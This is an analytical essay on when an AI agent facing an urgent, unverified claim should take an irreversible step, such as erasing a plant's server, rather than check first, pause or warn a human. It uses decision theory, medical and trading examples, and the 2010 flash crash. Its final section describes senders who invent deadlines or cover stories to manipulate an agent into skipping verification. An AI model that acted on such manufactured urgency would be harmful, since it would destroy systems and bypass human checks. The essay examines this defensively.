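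Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), as Narain and colleagues report, later found that for small risks, the prospect of learning leads a person to take a smaller first step if their prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk, and a larger one if it is less. Prudence here is a technical measure of how strongly uncertainty about the future makes someone hold back now.

Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated the exceptions to the irreversibility effect. They argue that some conditions in the literature are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so it can hold even when they fail. They also define the effect differently, as a move towards whichever first step leaves the most freedom later, which need not be the smallest step. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* similarly finds that the effect holds if information is worth more to someone in a more flexible position,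 but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

These results have mattered most in climate policy. Some economists have argued that uncertainty about warming is a reason to cut emissions more now, and others that it is a reason to cut them less. Mäler suggests that both could be right under different conditions. He considers a resource that people can restore at a constant cost per unit, and finds that the prospect of better information reduces initial use of the resource if that use is already large, but increases it if it is small. If the restoration cost instead rises smoothly from zero, he finds that the prospect of better information always favours caution.

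The chance to learn can also favour acting, when acting is the only way to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. They add that this strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on how much drilling it takes to find out. Erasing the server, by contrast, would probably destroy the login records that could show whether there was an intruder.

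### Inaction can be irreversible too

A worker may be permanently injured while the agent reads a sensor. In Arrow and Fisher's model, an owner who preserves the land loses a period's income from development, but she can still develop it later. The agent may lose the chance to act, because if the claim is true and the agent waits too long, the intruder will already have opened the valve. A rule that demands more evidence for irreversible actions, but none for irreversible omissions, would therefore be biased towards doing nothing.

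The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy. Postponing action avoids irrecoverable spending on controls that may prove unnecessary, but if warming is real, it continues during the delay, and some of its effects are also irreversible. A government that controls pollution can relax the controls if it later finds the danger was small, whereas if it waits and the danger turns out to be large, the damage may be permanent. In this case, Arrow and Fisher's own reasoning can support acting early, because acting keeps the choice open.

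An agent can't always settle the matter by choosing the more flexible position. Graham-Tomasi describes a definition by Jones and Ostroy, under which one position is more flexible than another if, at any given cost and in every state of the world, it lets you reach at least as many new positions. By this definition, neither option at the plant is more flexible. Leaving the server alone keeps more possibilities open if the claim is false, but if the claim is true, it may make it impossible to protect the workers, while erasing the server keeps that possible. Even where one position is clearly more flexible, Graham-Tomasi points out that the gain in the value of information has to outweigh what the decision-maker gives up to stay flexible.

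The agent therefore has to compare the irreversible losses from acting at once with those from checking first. At *p* = 50%, erasing the server at once has a 50% chance of needlessly losing 40, an expected loss of 20. Checking first has a 50% chance of losing the 15 that the delay makes unrecoverable, an expected loss of 7.5. The difference is the 12.5 in favour of checking. If the check took long enough to halve the benefit of acting on a true claim, the expected loss from waiting would be 25, and the agent should erase the server at once even though it couldn't be restored.

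## How does the cost of delay change the answer?

In the last section's example, 85% of the benefit remained after the check. A slower check or a faster intruder would leave less, so the agent needs a rule that works for whatever share remains.

### The odds rule

Suppose again that the check is perfect. Erasing the server at once is worth *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C. If the agent checks first, it erases the server only if the claim is true, and by then the erasure is worth *s* × B, so checking is worth *p* × *s* × B. Acting at once is better when

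*p* × B − (1 − *p*) × C > *p* × *s* × B

Collecting the terms in B gives *p* × B × (1 − *s*) > (1 − *p*) × C, and so

*p* / (1 − *p*) > C / (B × (1 − *s*))

The left side is the odds that the claim is true. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. The right side is the loss from a needless erasure divided by the benefit that the delay destroys. When *s* = 0.85, the right side is 40/15, or about 2.7, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. If no check can finish in time, *s* is 0 and the right side is 40/100, which gives the familiar 29%. If checking causes no delay, *s* is 1, and the agent should act at once only if it is already certain.

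The table shows the probability above which acting at once is better than checking.

| Surviving share | B = 100, C = 40 | B = 1,000, C = 40 | B = 100, C = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 7% | 89% |
| 0.85 | 73% | 21% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 44% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rule uses B only in the product B × (1 − *s*), the benefit lost by waiting, so a more serious danger justifies acting at once only to the extent that waiting loses benefit. When B was 1,000 and *p* was 5%, erasing the server at once was worth +12, which was better than declining. But checking first is worth 42.5 in the same case if it preserves 85% of the benefit. A claim with a 5% chance of being true justifies acting at once only if the delay would destroy more than 19 × 40 = 760 units of benefit.

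The agent doesn't need a precise value of *s* either. At *p* = 50%, it should check first if more than 60% of the benefit would survive the delay. At *p* = 90%, that threshold rises to about 96%.

A fallible check is worth less than a perfect one, so the agent should act at once on weaker evidence. With the sensors that confirm 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones, and *s* = 0.85, acting at once is better when *p* is above about 62%, compared with 73% for a perfect check. If these sensors took no time, the agent should check when *p* is between about 2% and 79%. The delay narrows that range to between about 2.5% and 62%.

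### Measuring the cost of delay

In papers from the 1990s that went online in 2013, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and several co-authors worked out how to build such costs into programs that advise doctors and flight engineers. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, make the value of an outcome depend on the action, the true state of the world and the delay before acting. They then define the expected cost of delayed action as

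max over actions of Σ P(state) × value(action, state, now) − max over actions of Σ P(state) × value(action, state, later)

The measure uses the same probabilities in both halves, so it leaves out anything the agent might learn while waiting. At the plant, it equals the loss from delay alone in the last section, which was 7.5 at *p* = 50%.

One of their examples shows why the most likely explanation may be a poor guide to urgency. A program assesses an unconscious motorcyclist at the scene of an accident. The most likely problem is a severe, permanent brain injury, which prompt treatment would do little to help. There is also a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, which needs immediate treatment, so the ambulance should hurry because of the less likely diagnosis. An agent with several alarms could likewise rank them by how much would be lost by waiting, instead of by how likely they are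 to be true.

The measure assumes that whoever acts later will choose well. Horvitz and Seiver adjust it for the chance of a bad choice. Suppose *p* is 50%, and there is a one in five chance that somebody wrongly decides to leave the server alone after the delay. The later choice is then worth 18 instead of 22.5, and the cost of delay rises from 7.5 to 12. The paper's formulas make the unadjusted measure a lower bound on the cost of delay, since a bad choice later can only add to the loss, although the paper calls it an upper bound.

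Delay also includes the time it takes to absorb the result of a check. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013) describes Vista, a system that helped engineers at NASA's Mission Control monitor the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine developed a fault during a burn, continuing could destroy the Shuttle, while stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The computer already had the sensor readings and could display them with almost no effort, but the engineers needed time to read them. Horvitz and Barry therefore subtract the loss caused by that delay when they calculate how much a further piece of information is worth. Similarly, ten thousand lines of login records may take too long to read even if they are easy to open.

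The hardest part is putting numbers on the losses. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) ask a person to imagine having an acute illness and to choose between treatment after a given delay and an instant cure that carries some chance of immediate, painless death. The chance of death at which the person has no preference measures how bad the delayed treatment would be, and repeating the question for longer delays shows how much harm each extra minute adds. They express the result in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death, per second. People could hardly answer such questions during an emergency, so Horvitz and Rutledge mostly used values that an expert had provided beforehand for typical cases. A plant operator could also provide such values for its agent in advance.

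### Three shapes of loss

Horvitz and Seiver distinguish three common ways in which delay causes losses. In the first, which they call urgency, the loss grows steadily with time. In the second, there is a deadline, and waiting causes little or no loss before it but a large loss after it. In the third, there is a deadline, but its exact time is unknown.

The plant could face any of these. Gas may be leaking slowly, so the benefit of erasing the server falls by 3 units a minute. Or the valve may be set to open in exactly ten minutes, or be equally likely to open at any moment in the next twenty. The table shows the surviving share after a quick check and a slow one, with the probability needed to justify acting at once.

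| Shape of loss | Five-minute check | Fifteen-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, 3 units a minute | *s* = 0.85, 73% | *s* = 0.55, 47% |
| Fixed deadline at ten minutes | *s* = 1, 100% | *s* = 0, 29% |
| Uncertain deadline within twenty minutes | *s* = 0.75, 62% | *s* = 0.25, 35% |

The average deadline in the last row is also ten minutes, but the answers differ from those for a fixed deadline. If the agent knows the valve will stay shut for ten minutes, it can run the five-minute check and still act in time, but if it knows only the average, there is a one in four chance that the check will finish too late.

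When the deadline is uncertain, time passing without incident is evidence against the claim. If the claim is true, there is a 50% chance that the valve will have opened within ten minutes, whereas if it is false, the valve will certainly have stayed shut. So if *p* was 50% and nothing has happened after ten minutes, *p* should fall to 33%. The agent can either keep *p* at 50% and count the erasure as worth half as much, or lower *p* to 33% and keep the full benefit of 100. Either method gives the same decision, but using both would count the delay twice.

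The agent may not know when the danger began. Suppose an intruder needs ten minutes to open the valve, and is equally likely to have started just now or eight minutes ago. A five-minute check then has a 50% chance of finishing in time, and the required probability is 44%. Horvitz and Seiver point out that the starting time matters most when the loss is not proportional to the delay. If the plant instead loses 3 units every minute, a five-minute delay loses 15 no matter when the leak began, as long as the plant still has at least 15 to lose.

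### When it is too late to act

As the benefit of the drastic step shrinks, the break-even probability rises. Horvitz and Rutledge graph this for a medical decision, where the probability needed to justify treatment increases as the treatment becomes less useful. At the plant, the break-even probability after a delay is C / (*s* × B + C). The table assumes a steady loss of 3 units a minute and a *p* of 49%, its value after the sensors' confirmation.

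| Minutes waited | Benefit if the claim is true | Break-even probability | Value of erasing at *p* = 49% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 29% | 28.6 |
| 10 | 70 | 36% | 13.9 |
| 20 | 40 | 50% | −0.8 |
| 30 | 10 | 80% | −15.5 |

Erasing the server after twenty minutes is slightly worse than never erasing it, even though erasing it at the start would have been the right choice. An agent that calculated a threshold of 29% when the message arrived and still used it half an hour later would make a serious mistake. Urgency is often a reason to act now or not at all, and an agent that has missed its chance shouldn't try to make up for it by acting late.

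B is the harm that erasing the server averts minus the damage that the erasure does. If that damage is 40 units whether or not the claim is true, a B of 100 means that erasing averts 140 units of harm. Once less than 40 units of harm remain avoidable, erasing the server is worse than declining, even if the agent can see the valve opening and is certain that the claim is true.

### When should the agent stop checking?

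So far the agent has made one check and then decided. In practice it can decide after each check whether to make another. The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the standard method for such problems in the 1940s. After each observation, the tester calculates how much more likely the evidence so far would be under one hypothesis than under the other. The tester continues while that ratio is between two limits and stops when it reaches either of them.

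Wald's version concerned error rates. In the Bayesian version, the tester starts with a probability and weighs the losses. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, credit Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick with solving it in 1949. If there are only two possible states of the world and each moment of testing costs the same, the limits for stopping stay constant over time.

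Suppose each reading at the plant points the right way two times out of three, so that a confirmation doubles the odds and a denial halves them. Each reading costs 1 unit, whether or not the claim is true, and the benefit of erasing the server doesn't decline. Starting from *p* = 50%, the best plan is:

- Erase the server once confirmations outnumber denials by two, which puts *p* at 80%.
- Decline once denials outnumber confirmations by four, which puts *p* at about 6%.
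- Otherwise, take another reading.

This takes between six and seven readings on average and is worth 36.4 after subtracting their cost, compared with 30 for erasing the server immediately. Only the current balance of evidence matters, so an agent that has taken twenty readings and is back at 50% should continue just as it would have at the start. It can't recover the cost of the earlier readings.

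Fudenberg and colleagues show that this changes if the tester doesn't know how much is at stake. If the evidence for two options of unknown value is still balanced after a long time, the tester should conclude that the options are probably about equally good. The tester then has little to gain from finding out which is better, so the limits should narrow over time. At the plant, the agent knows the stakes, and inconclusive readings don't reduce them.

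They also prove that, if the cost of testing can vary freely over time, any pair of limits can be justified by some pattern of costs. So to judge whether an agent stopped checking too soon, you need to know what it had reason to believe about the cost of waiting, as well as when it stopped.

#### A program that decided how long to think

An urgent claim doesn't fit the constant-cost model well, because another minute of checking may be harmless if the claim is false and disastrous if it is true. Horvitz and Rutledge built a program called Protos to deal with changing costs of this kind. It calculated the probability of a diagnosis more and more precisely, and before each step it estimated whether the extra precision was worth the delay.

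In one case, a patient had very low blood pressure, either from heart failure or from having too little blood. One treatment removes fluid and the other adds it, and the wrong one could kill. Protos calculated for 115 seconds before recommending treatment for heart failure. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure further, so that the value of the right treatment fell eight times as fast, Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds. By their formula, the treatment still had about 79% of its value after 30 seconds, but would have had only about 40% after 115.

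But Protos looked only one step ahead, so it sometimes judged each further step worthwhile while the expected value of its eventual decision kept falling. A faster loss sometimes even made it deliberate for longer, because the treatment threshold moved with its probability estimate and the two stayed close together. An agent that considers only whether one more check is worthwhile could make the same mistake. It would do better to compare whole plans, such as checking for up to five minutes and then deciding.

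#### Fixed deadlines

If the drastic step keeps its full benefit until a known deadline and readings are free, the agent should keep checking until the last moment when the step would still work. Waiting until then loses nothing, and by Good's theorem free evidence can't lower the expected value. That moment comes before the deadline because the step takes time. If the valve will open in ten minutes and erasing the server takes three, the agent has to decide by the seventh minute.

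Suppose the agent starts from *p* = 50% and has time for five free readings of the same quality as before. It should erase the server if at least two of them confirm the claim, because even two confirmations and three denials leave *p* at 33%, above the 29% threshold for erasing. This plan is worth about 37.

Once the agent has two confirmations, no later reading can change its choice, so it loses nothing by erasing the server immediately. It should do so if there is any chance that the deadline is earlier than it thinks.

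Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, find something similar for statistical tests that can be stopped at any time. Their tests aim to detect a real effect before a deadline while keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen level, rather than weighing a loss C. When the measurements follow a bell curve, the best test never stops early, because the remaining measurements could always reverse the result. With yes-or-no data it can stop sooner, though it stays cautious until close to the deadline.

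They also recommend that the tester interpret the data more aggressively when the reward shrinks exponentially with time. But if the reward shrinks too quickly, this strategy may never detect a real effect. For readings like those at the plant, their formula implies that this happens if the reward falls to about 37% of its value in fewer than 4.3 readings.

#### Random deadlines

The agent will rarely know the deadline. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who can claim a reward that may be positive or negative. A noisy signal gradually reveals which it is, but the reward disappears at a random time. The paper's example is a company interviewing an applicant who might accept an offer elsewhere. The deadline can depend on the applicant's ability, since strong applicants tend to be hired sooner.

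At the plant, claiming the reward means erasing the server. Campbell and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to keep watching until the probability reaches a boundary, which can change over time, and then act immediately. Giving up early normally has no benefit, because watching carries no penalty in their model. In general, the boundary has no simple formula but satisfies an integral equation, and it doesn't have to rise or fall steadily.

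The boundary follows a simpler pattern under some further conditions, which a steady loss at the plant would meet. Suppose checking has to end after five minutes, when the benefit has fallen to 85. As that deadline approaches, the boundary tends to the break-even probability for the remaining benefit, which is 40/125, or 32%. Before then, the agent should require a probability above break-even, because another reading might still prevent a mistake. This extra margin, measured as a ratio of odds, never grows and eventually disappears.

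All this assumes that the agent knows how likely the deadline is to fall at each moment, which is a strong assumption if its only source is the person making the claim. Campbell and colleagues also assume that someone who acts too late gains and loses nothing. An agent that erased the server after the valve had opened would still lose the server, so it has more reason to check that it isn't too late.

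### Improving information and expiring options

An agent usually has several options, and some will last longer than others. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, model decisions that take place in stages. At the end of each stage, the agent learns something new and permanently loses at least one option. They separate the options that are about to expire from those that will persist, and compare three values for the persistent ones:

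1. Take the best persistent option now.
2. Choose a persistent option now, but carry it out after the news arrives.
3. Wait for the news, and then choose.

If the agent can still erase the server after the check, its options are the three courses of action from the previous section. The gain from learning (the quasi-option value) is the difference between the values of the last two, and the cost of delay is the difference between the values of the first two. At *p* = 50%, the gain from learning is 20 and the cost of delay is 7.5.

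Liu and colleagues prove that the agent can leave every persistent option for later if the gain from learning is at least as large as the cost of delay. Waiting for the news and then choosing is worth at least as much as the best persistent option now, plus the gain, minus the cost, so under this condition waiting is at least as good as taking any persistent option now. The model treats "end this stage and move on" as one of the expiring options, so the agent can find a best choice by looking at the expiring options alone.

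At *p* = 80%, the gain is only 8 and the cost is 12, so the result no longer applies. Under a second theorem, which covers this case, the agent should add back any persistent option worth more than the best expiring one. Here, that option is erasing the server, which is worth 72, while the best expiring option is worth 68. If the agent ignored it, it would lose at most the cost minus the gain, which is 4.

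Waiting can still be the right choice when the test isn't met. The cost of delay in the theorem has to cover every persistent option, including bad ones the agent would never choose, so one of those can raise it above what the agent would actually lose by waiting. The agent also needs estimates of both the gain and the cost before it can apply the test.

The theorem also requires that the persistent options be certain to remain available after the news arrives. If the agent is about to lose its access to the server, erasing the server is an expiring option, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent can wait. Liu and colleagues call their result the Expiring-Actions-First Principle, but they say explicitly that it doesn't mean an agent should take an option just because it is about to disappear. The agent has to compare taking the expiring option with letting it expire, and at *p* = 5%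 erasing the server is worth −33 even if this is the last chance.

They tested the idea in simulations, including one of a firm that orders stock from two suppliers. The cheaper supplier stops taking orders before the firm receives an updated demand forecast, while the more expensive one remains available. Waiting to order from the expensive supplier was initially free. They then added a surcharge for late orders and calculated exactly when it would change the firm's best choice. Once the surcharge passed about 0.54 per unit, the firm should sometimes order from the expensive supplier early.

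However, at a surcharge of 1, a learning program that always had to wait earned more over full runs than one that could order early, even though the exact calculations showed an average loss of 2.6 from the restriction in the situations they compared. Liu and colleagues suggest that having fewer options made the task easier to learn with limited training. At higher surcharges, the restricted program earned less than the other. A fixed rule to wait can therefore help an agent that chooses imperfectly, as long as the surcharge for waiting is low.

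## What can an agent do while it checks?

The benefit of erasing the server shrinks while the agent at the plant checks the claim, but the agent can often slow that loss with a holding action. If the intruder is working over the internet, the agent can disconnect the server from the outside network, call the control room, and reconnect the server a few minutes later if the warning was false.

### What a hold is worth

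Suppose disconnecting the server costs 1 unit, whether or not the claim is true, and keeps 98% of the benefit available during the check instead of 85%. The check is perfect, as before. The agent's options are then worth:

- 140*p* − 40 if it erases the server at once
- 85*p* if it only checks
- 98*p* − 1 if it disconnects the server and checks

Holding preserves an extra 13 units when the claim is true, so it beats checking alone if 13*p* is greater than 1, or *p* is above about 8%. Erasing the server at once beats holding only if 42*p* is greater than 39, or *p* is above about 93%.

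| Probability that the claim is true | Erase now | Check only | Hold and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −33 | 4.25 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 30 | 42.5 | 48 |
| 90% | 86 | 76.5 | 87.2 |
| 95% | 93 | 80.75 | 92.1 |

At 90%, an agent that can't disconnect the server should erase it, and an agent that can disconnect it shouldn't.

For other cases, let *h* be the cost of the hold and *s*ₕ the surviving share when the agent uses it. Holding beats checking alone when

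*p* > *h* / (B × (*s*ₕ − *s*))

and the drastic step beats holding when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (C − *h*) / (B × (1 − *s*ₕ) + *h*)

The second formula is the odds rule with the hold included, and it shows why the hold raises the threshold so much. The only advantage of erasing the server at once is that it saves what the delay would destroy. Without the hold, that is 15 units. With the hold, the delay destroys only 2 units, and skipping the hold saves 1 more, so the agent would be risking a needless erasure to save 3. The odds required for erasing at once therefore rise from 40/15, or about 2.7, to 39/3, or 13, even if the danger is as serious as the sender claims.

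When the danger is more serious, a hold is worthwhile on weaker evidence. If B is 1,000, disconnecting the server while checking is better than only checking once the probability is above about 0.8%. Erasing the server at once is best only above 65%, compared with 21% if the agent has no way to hold.

The 93% figure depends on the check being perfect. With the fallible sensors from the earlier examples, the hold raises the threshold for erasing at once only from 62% to 74%. But a hold can also give the agent time for a better check. If the agent can read the sensors and telephone someone as reliable as they are, and 96% of the benefit remains after both checks, the threshold is about 85%.

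Firms face a similar three-way choice when they adopt new technology. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper from an investment firm, models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait to see how the technology develops. Tewari finds that a pilot beats waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pilot. A hold has to pass the same kind of test. But a pilot can increase what the firm earns later, while a hold only slows a loss, so the hold at the plant can never be worth more than the 13 units it preserves.

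### Stopping, limiting and warning

Some holds stop a process, for example by suspending a payment before it clears or pausing a scheduled job. Others let the process continue but limit what it can reach, as disconnecting the server does. A warning brings in someone better placed to act. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly notes that cancellation windows, access revocation and human escalation solve different problems.

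The agent therefore has to choose a hold that blocks the particular danger it faces. Disconnecting the server cuts off an intruder who is typing commands from elsewhere, but it doesn't stop a program he has already left on the server to open the valve. If the agent thinks those two possibilities are equally likely, the hold preserves an average of 91.5% of the benefit instead of 98%.

A warning can be worth more than either of the other kinds, because the recipient may have a better remedy. Suppose the shift supervisor can close a second valve by hand. As before, erasing the server averts 140 units of harm but does 40 units of damage. By closing the valve after a short hold, the supervisor might avert 98% of the harm, or about 137 units, and destroy nothing. Even if the agent were certain that the claim was true, it should call her before erasing the server, though she probably won't answer.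 Waiting for her loses 3 units (the hold, plus the benefit lost during it), and her remedy is worth 39 units more than erasing the server after the hold, so an 8% chance of reaching her is enough to justify the call.

The agent also learns from the call. The supervisor may report that the valve is shut or that an engineer is testing it. The agent would learn much less by cutting a cable.

However, warnings are often irreversible in a strict sense. Waghmare and Sufi put any message deliberately sent to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete it, because nobody can make the recipients forget it. Under that rule, a call to the fire service is in the same class as erasing the plant's only records. An agent limited to reversible steps couldn't make the call, although a mistaken call usually does far less damage than a mistaken erasure. Waghmare and Sufi say that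 reversibility can't replace a judgement of severity.

### The trading pause of May 6, 2010

Financial exchanges have used automatic holds for decades. One such hold operated during the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and recovered within the hour. The main account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

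At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts (E-minis) worth about $4.1 billion. Its target rate was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes while prices fell rapidly. By 2:45:28, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

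At that moment, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It is designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

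The pause did little harm, and it took effect at once because the exchange had chosen the trigger and the length in advance. How much of the recovery it caused is less clear. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, Duffy (2010) gave it some of the credit, noting that the E-mini stopped falling while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, continued its steep decline. Duffy was executive chairman of the company that owned the exchange, so he had an interest in the answer. By his own account, several firms had started buying again at the lowest price, apparently just before the pause began.

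The hold also covered only one contract. According to the joint report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. A hold in one place can move the harm somewhere else. Duffy said that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading, orders went to electronic venues with fewer buyers, which made some shares fall further.

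Regulators responded with wider and longer holds. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the SEC approved a rule in June 2010 that halted trading on all US exchanges for five minutes when the price of a covered stock moved 10% within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* now specifies that, outside US trading hours, a move of more than 3.5% within an hour triggers a two-minute pause.

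Later studies of such pauses had conflicting results. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that the pauses US stock exchanges introduced after the crash helped traders work out the right price during the break, but made prices less stable afterwards. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) found that prices were significantly less volatile after pauses on EU trading venues in 2016, although the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Both findings could be right, because the rules and markets differ. A single successful pause is therefore weak evidence that pausing generally helps.

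### How a hold can go wrong

The hold at the plant was very favourable because it cost 1 unit, preserved nearly everything, and was available immediately. The table shows how changing one of these assumptions affects the two thresholds.

| The hold | Holding beats checking alone above | Erasing at once beats holding above |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 8% | 93% |
| Costs 5 instead of 1 | 38% | 83% |
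| Has a one in ten chance of disabling the server for good | 29% | 92% |
| Needs permission, so only 92% of the benefit survives | 14% | 81% |
| Has only a 50% chance of stopping the intruder | 15% | 80% |

#### Harm from the hold itself

Stopping a ventilator to check whether someone has tampered with it could kill the patient, so that hold is itself a drastic step. Pausing a payment system blocks wages and medical supplies as well as fraud. At the plant, once disconnecting the server does more than about 9.5 units of harm, it is not the best option at any probability. The agent should then check without disconnecting the server below 73% and erase it at once above 73%, just as it would if disconnecting were impossible.

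An agent may not foresee the harm from stopping a system, because other systems can depend on it. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that first tries each containment measure on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, which other computers use to find addresses.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, measured the benefit of this kind of rehearsal. They created five types of fault in a test version of a social network and let a language model of roughly GPT-4's ability choose repairs, including restarts and limits on traffic. When the model's repairs went ahead directly, they degraded 25.6% of the services that had been working. When a program simulated each repair first and sent the risky ones to a human, 5.2% were degraded. The simulation took about eight seconds, and humans had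 to review 35% of the actions. The study covered only one test system. At the plant, an eight-second delay would matter little unless the valve was about to open within the minute.

#### Holds that leave something behind

The agent may not be able to undo a hold completely. Waghmare and Sufi found that closing a browser tab can lose a draft, depending on the kind of text box the user was typing in. Cai and colleagues used 30 hand-labelled recovery records to score five types of repair from 0 to 1 for how easily an operator can undo them. Going back to an earlier configuration scored 0.90, limiting traffic 0.45, redirecting it 0.30, and restarting a service 0.10.

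Their program combines this score with the damage that the simulation predicts:

confidence = 1 − (predicted damage / worst predicted damage among the candidates) × (1 − reversibility score)

By default, the system carries out a repair without asking a human if its confidence score is at least 0.6. The score depends on how damaging the repair is compared with the other candidates. A restart gets 0.10 and goes to a human if it is the most damaging candidate, but the same restart gets 0.70 and goes ahead if the model also proposes something three times as damaging. An agent that judged its holds this way could approve a bad one because it had thought of something worse, so it should compare each hold's damage with a fixed limit.

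Suppose disconnecting the plant's server has a one in ten chance of permanently damaging it, which would lose 40 units. This risk matters only if the claim is false, because if it is true the agent will erase the server anyway. The claim must now be 29% likely to be true, instead of 8%, before disconnecting the server while checking is better than checking alone. The threshold for erasing the server barely changes, because a one in ten chance of losing it is still much better than destroying it for certain.

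#### Permission to hold

If the agent lacks permission to disconnect the server and can't get it in time, it loses that option and the threshold for erasing at once returns to 73%. Whether the agent may act on its own judgement above that threshold is a separate question of authority. If permission arrives late, the hold preserves less. An operator can avoid both problems by approving particular holds in advance. A plant that lets its agent erase a server should also let it disconnect one. The agent in *SENTINEL-RL* can isolate an email or cut off a live session by itself and must supply a script for reversing each action, but it needs explicit human authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential.

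#### False alarms that force a shutdown

An attacker's goal may be to trigger the hold. Someone who can't break into the plant might still be able to take its server offline by sending a frightening message, and can do it again the next day. Suppose 100 warnings arrive in a year and 10 are true. Disconnecting the server every time gains 10 × 13 − 100 = 30 units over checking alone. If a hoaxer sends another 100 warnings, the same policy does 70 units worse than checking alone, because the probability that a given warning is true has fallen from 10% to 5%, below the 8% needed to justify a hold.

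The loss may be larger than that, because a plant that has lost its connection twice in an hour may cope less well with a third interruption. The agent should therefore count the holds it has made and raise *h* accordingly. It can also switch to a narrower hold, such as blocking one account instead of the whole connection, or telephone the supervisor before disconnecting anything. People adapt to a predictable hold even when there is no attacker. Hautsch and Horvath found that traders changed their behavior when they expected a trading pause.

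## What changes when the claimant may want to prevent checking?

So far we have treated the message at the plant as ordinary evidence, like a sensor reading with a known error rate. But a person may have written it and chosen the story, the deadline and the size of the danger it describes. If he knows the claim is false and wants the agent to erase the server, he has good reason to write a message that makes the agent skip the check, because a check would probably expose him.

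### A story that explains the check away

Suppose the sender adds that the intruder has frozen the valve's sensors. A normal reading would then fit his claim as well as an alarming one. If the agent believes him completely, it will expect the sensors to confirm 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones, which makes them useless. If it has no other check, the threshold for erasing the server at once drops from 62% to 29%.

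The agent doesn't have to believe the sender completely. If only one intruder in five could freeze the sensors, the sensors would still confirm 73% of true claims. At *p* = 50%, an instant reading would be worth 5.5, compared with 14 before the sender mentioned the sensors. The agent can also check an independent source that the story doesn't cover, such as a supervisor. The sender could discredit that source too, perhaps by adding that the supervisor is working with the intruder, but he would then be describing a much rarer kind of attack.

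### A deadline that nobody has verified

"No time to check" is a claim about the surviving share, *s*. If the agent accepts it, its estimate of *s* falls from 0.85 to 0, and the probability needed to justify acting at once falls from 73% to 29%, assuming a perfect check. The sender has lowered this threshold by changing what the agent believes about delay, without offering any further evidence that there is an intruder.

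The agent should treat the deadline as another uncertain claim. Let *d* be the probability that the deadline is real, assuming that the rest of the story is true. If it is real, checking loses the whole benefit. Suppose that otherwise checking loses nothing. The odds rule then becomes

*p* / (1 − *p*) > C / (B × *d*)

If *d* is 20%, the right side is 40/20 = 2, so the agent needs a probability of 67%. At *d* = 50% it needs 44%, and at *d* = 5% it needs 89%. If waiting would lose 15% of the benefit even without the deadline, the threshold at *d* = 20% falls from 67% to 56%.

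The deadline can also be evidence against the claim. A hoaxer always has a reason to say "there is no time", but an honest sender has a reason to say it only when it is true. Suppose 20% of true warnings include the phrase and 60% of false ones do. By Bayes' rule, reading it lowers *p* from 50% to 25%. So the agent shouldn't erase the server even if honest senders are always right about their deadlines, which would put the threshold for erasing it at 29%. Starting from 50%, the agent should act at once on a warning with the phrase only if the phrase is less than two and a half times as common in false warnings as in true ones.

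### Sellers who discourage comparison

Salespeople use deadlines in much the same way. A vacuum cleaner company that the psychologist Robert Cialdini infiltrated told its trainees to say they had time to visit each family only once. In *Search Deterrence*, Armstrong and Zhou (2013) worked out when such tactics are profitable.

In their model, a buyer meets a seller and learns the price and how much she likes the product. She can buy it or look elsewhere, but she has to leave and spend some effort to find out how good the alternative is. The seller can let her come back and pay the same price, charge her more if she comes back, ask for a deposit, or make an exploding offer, which means refusing to sell to her later.

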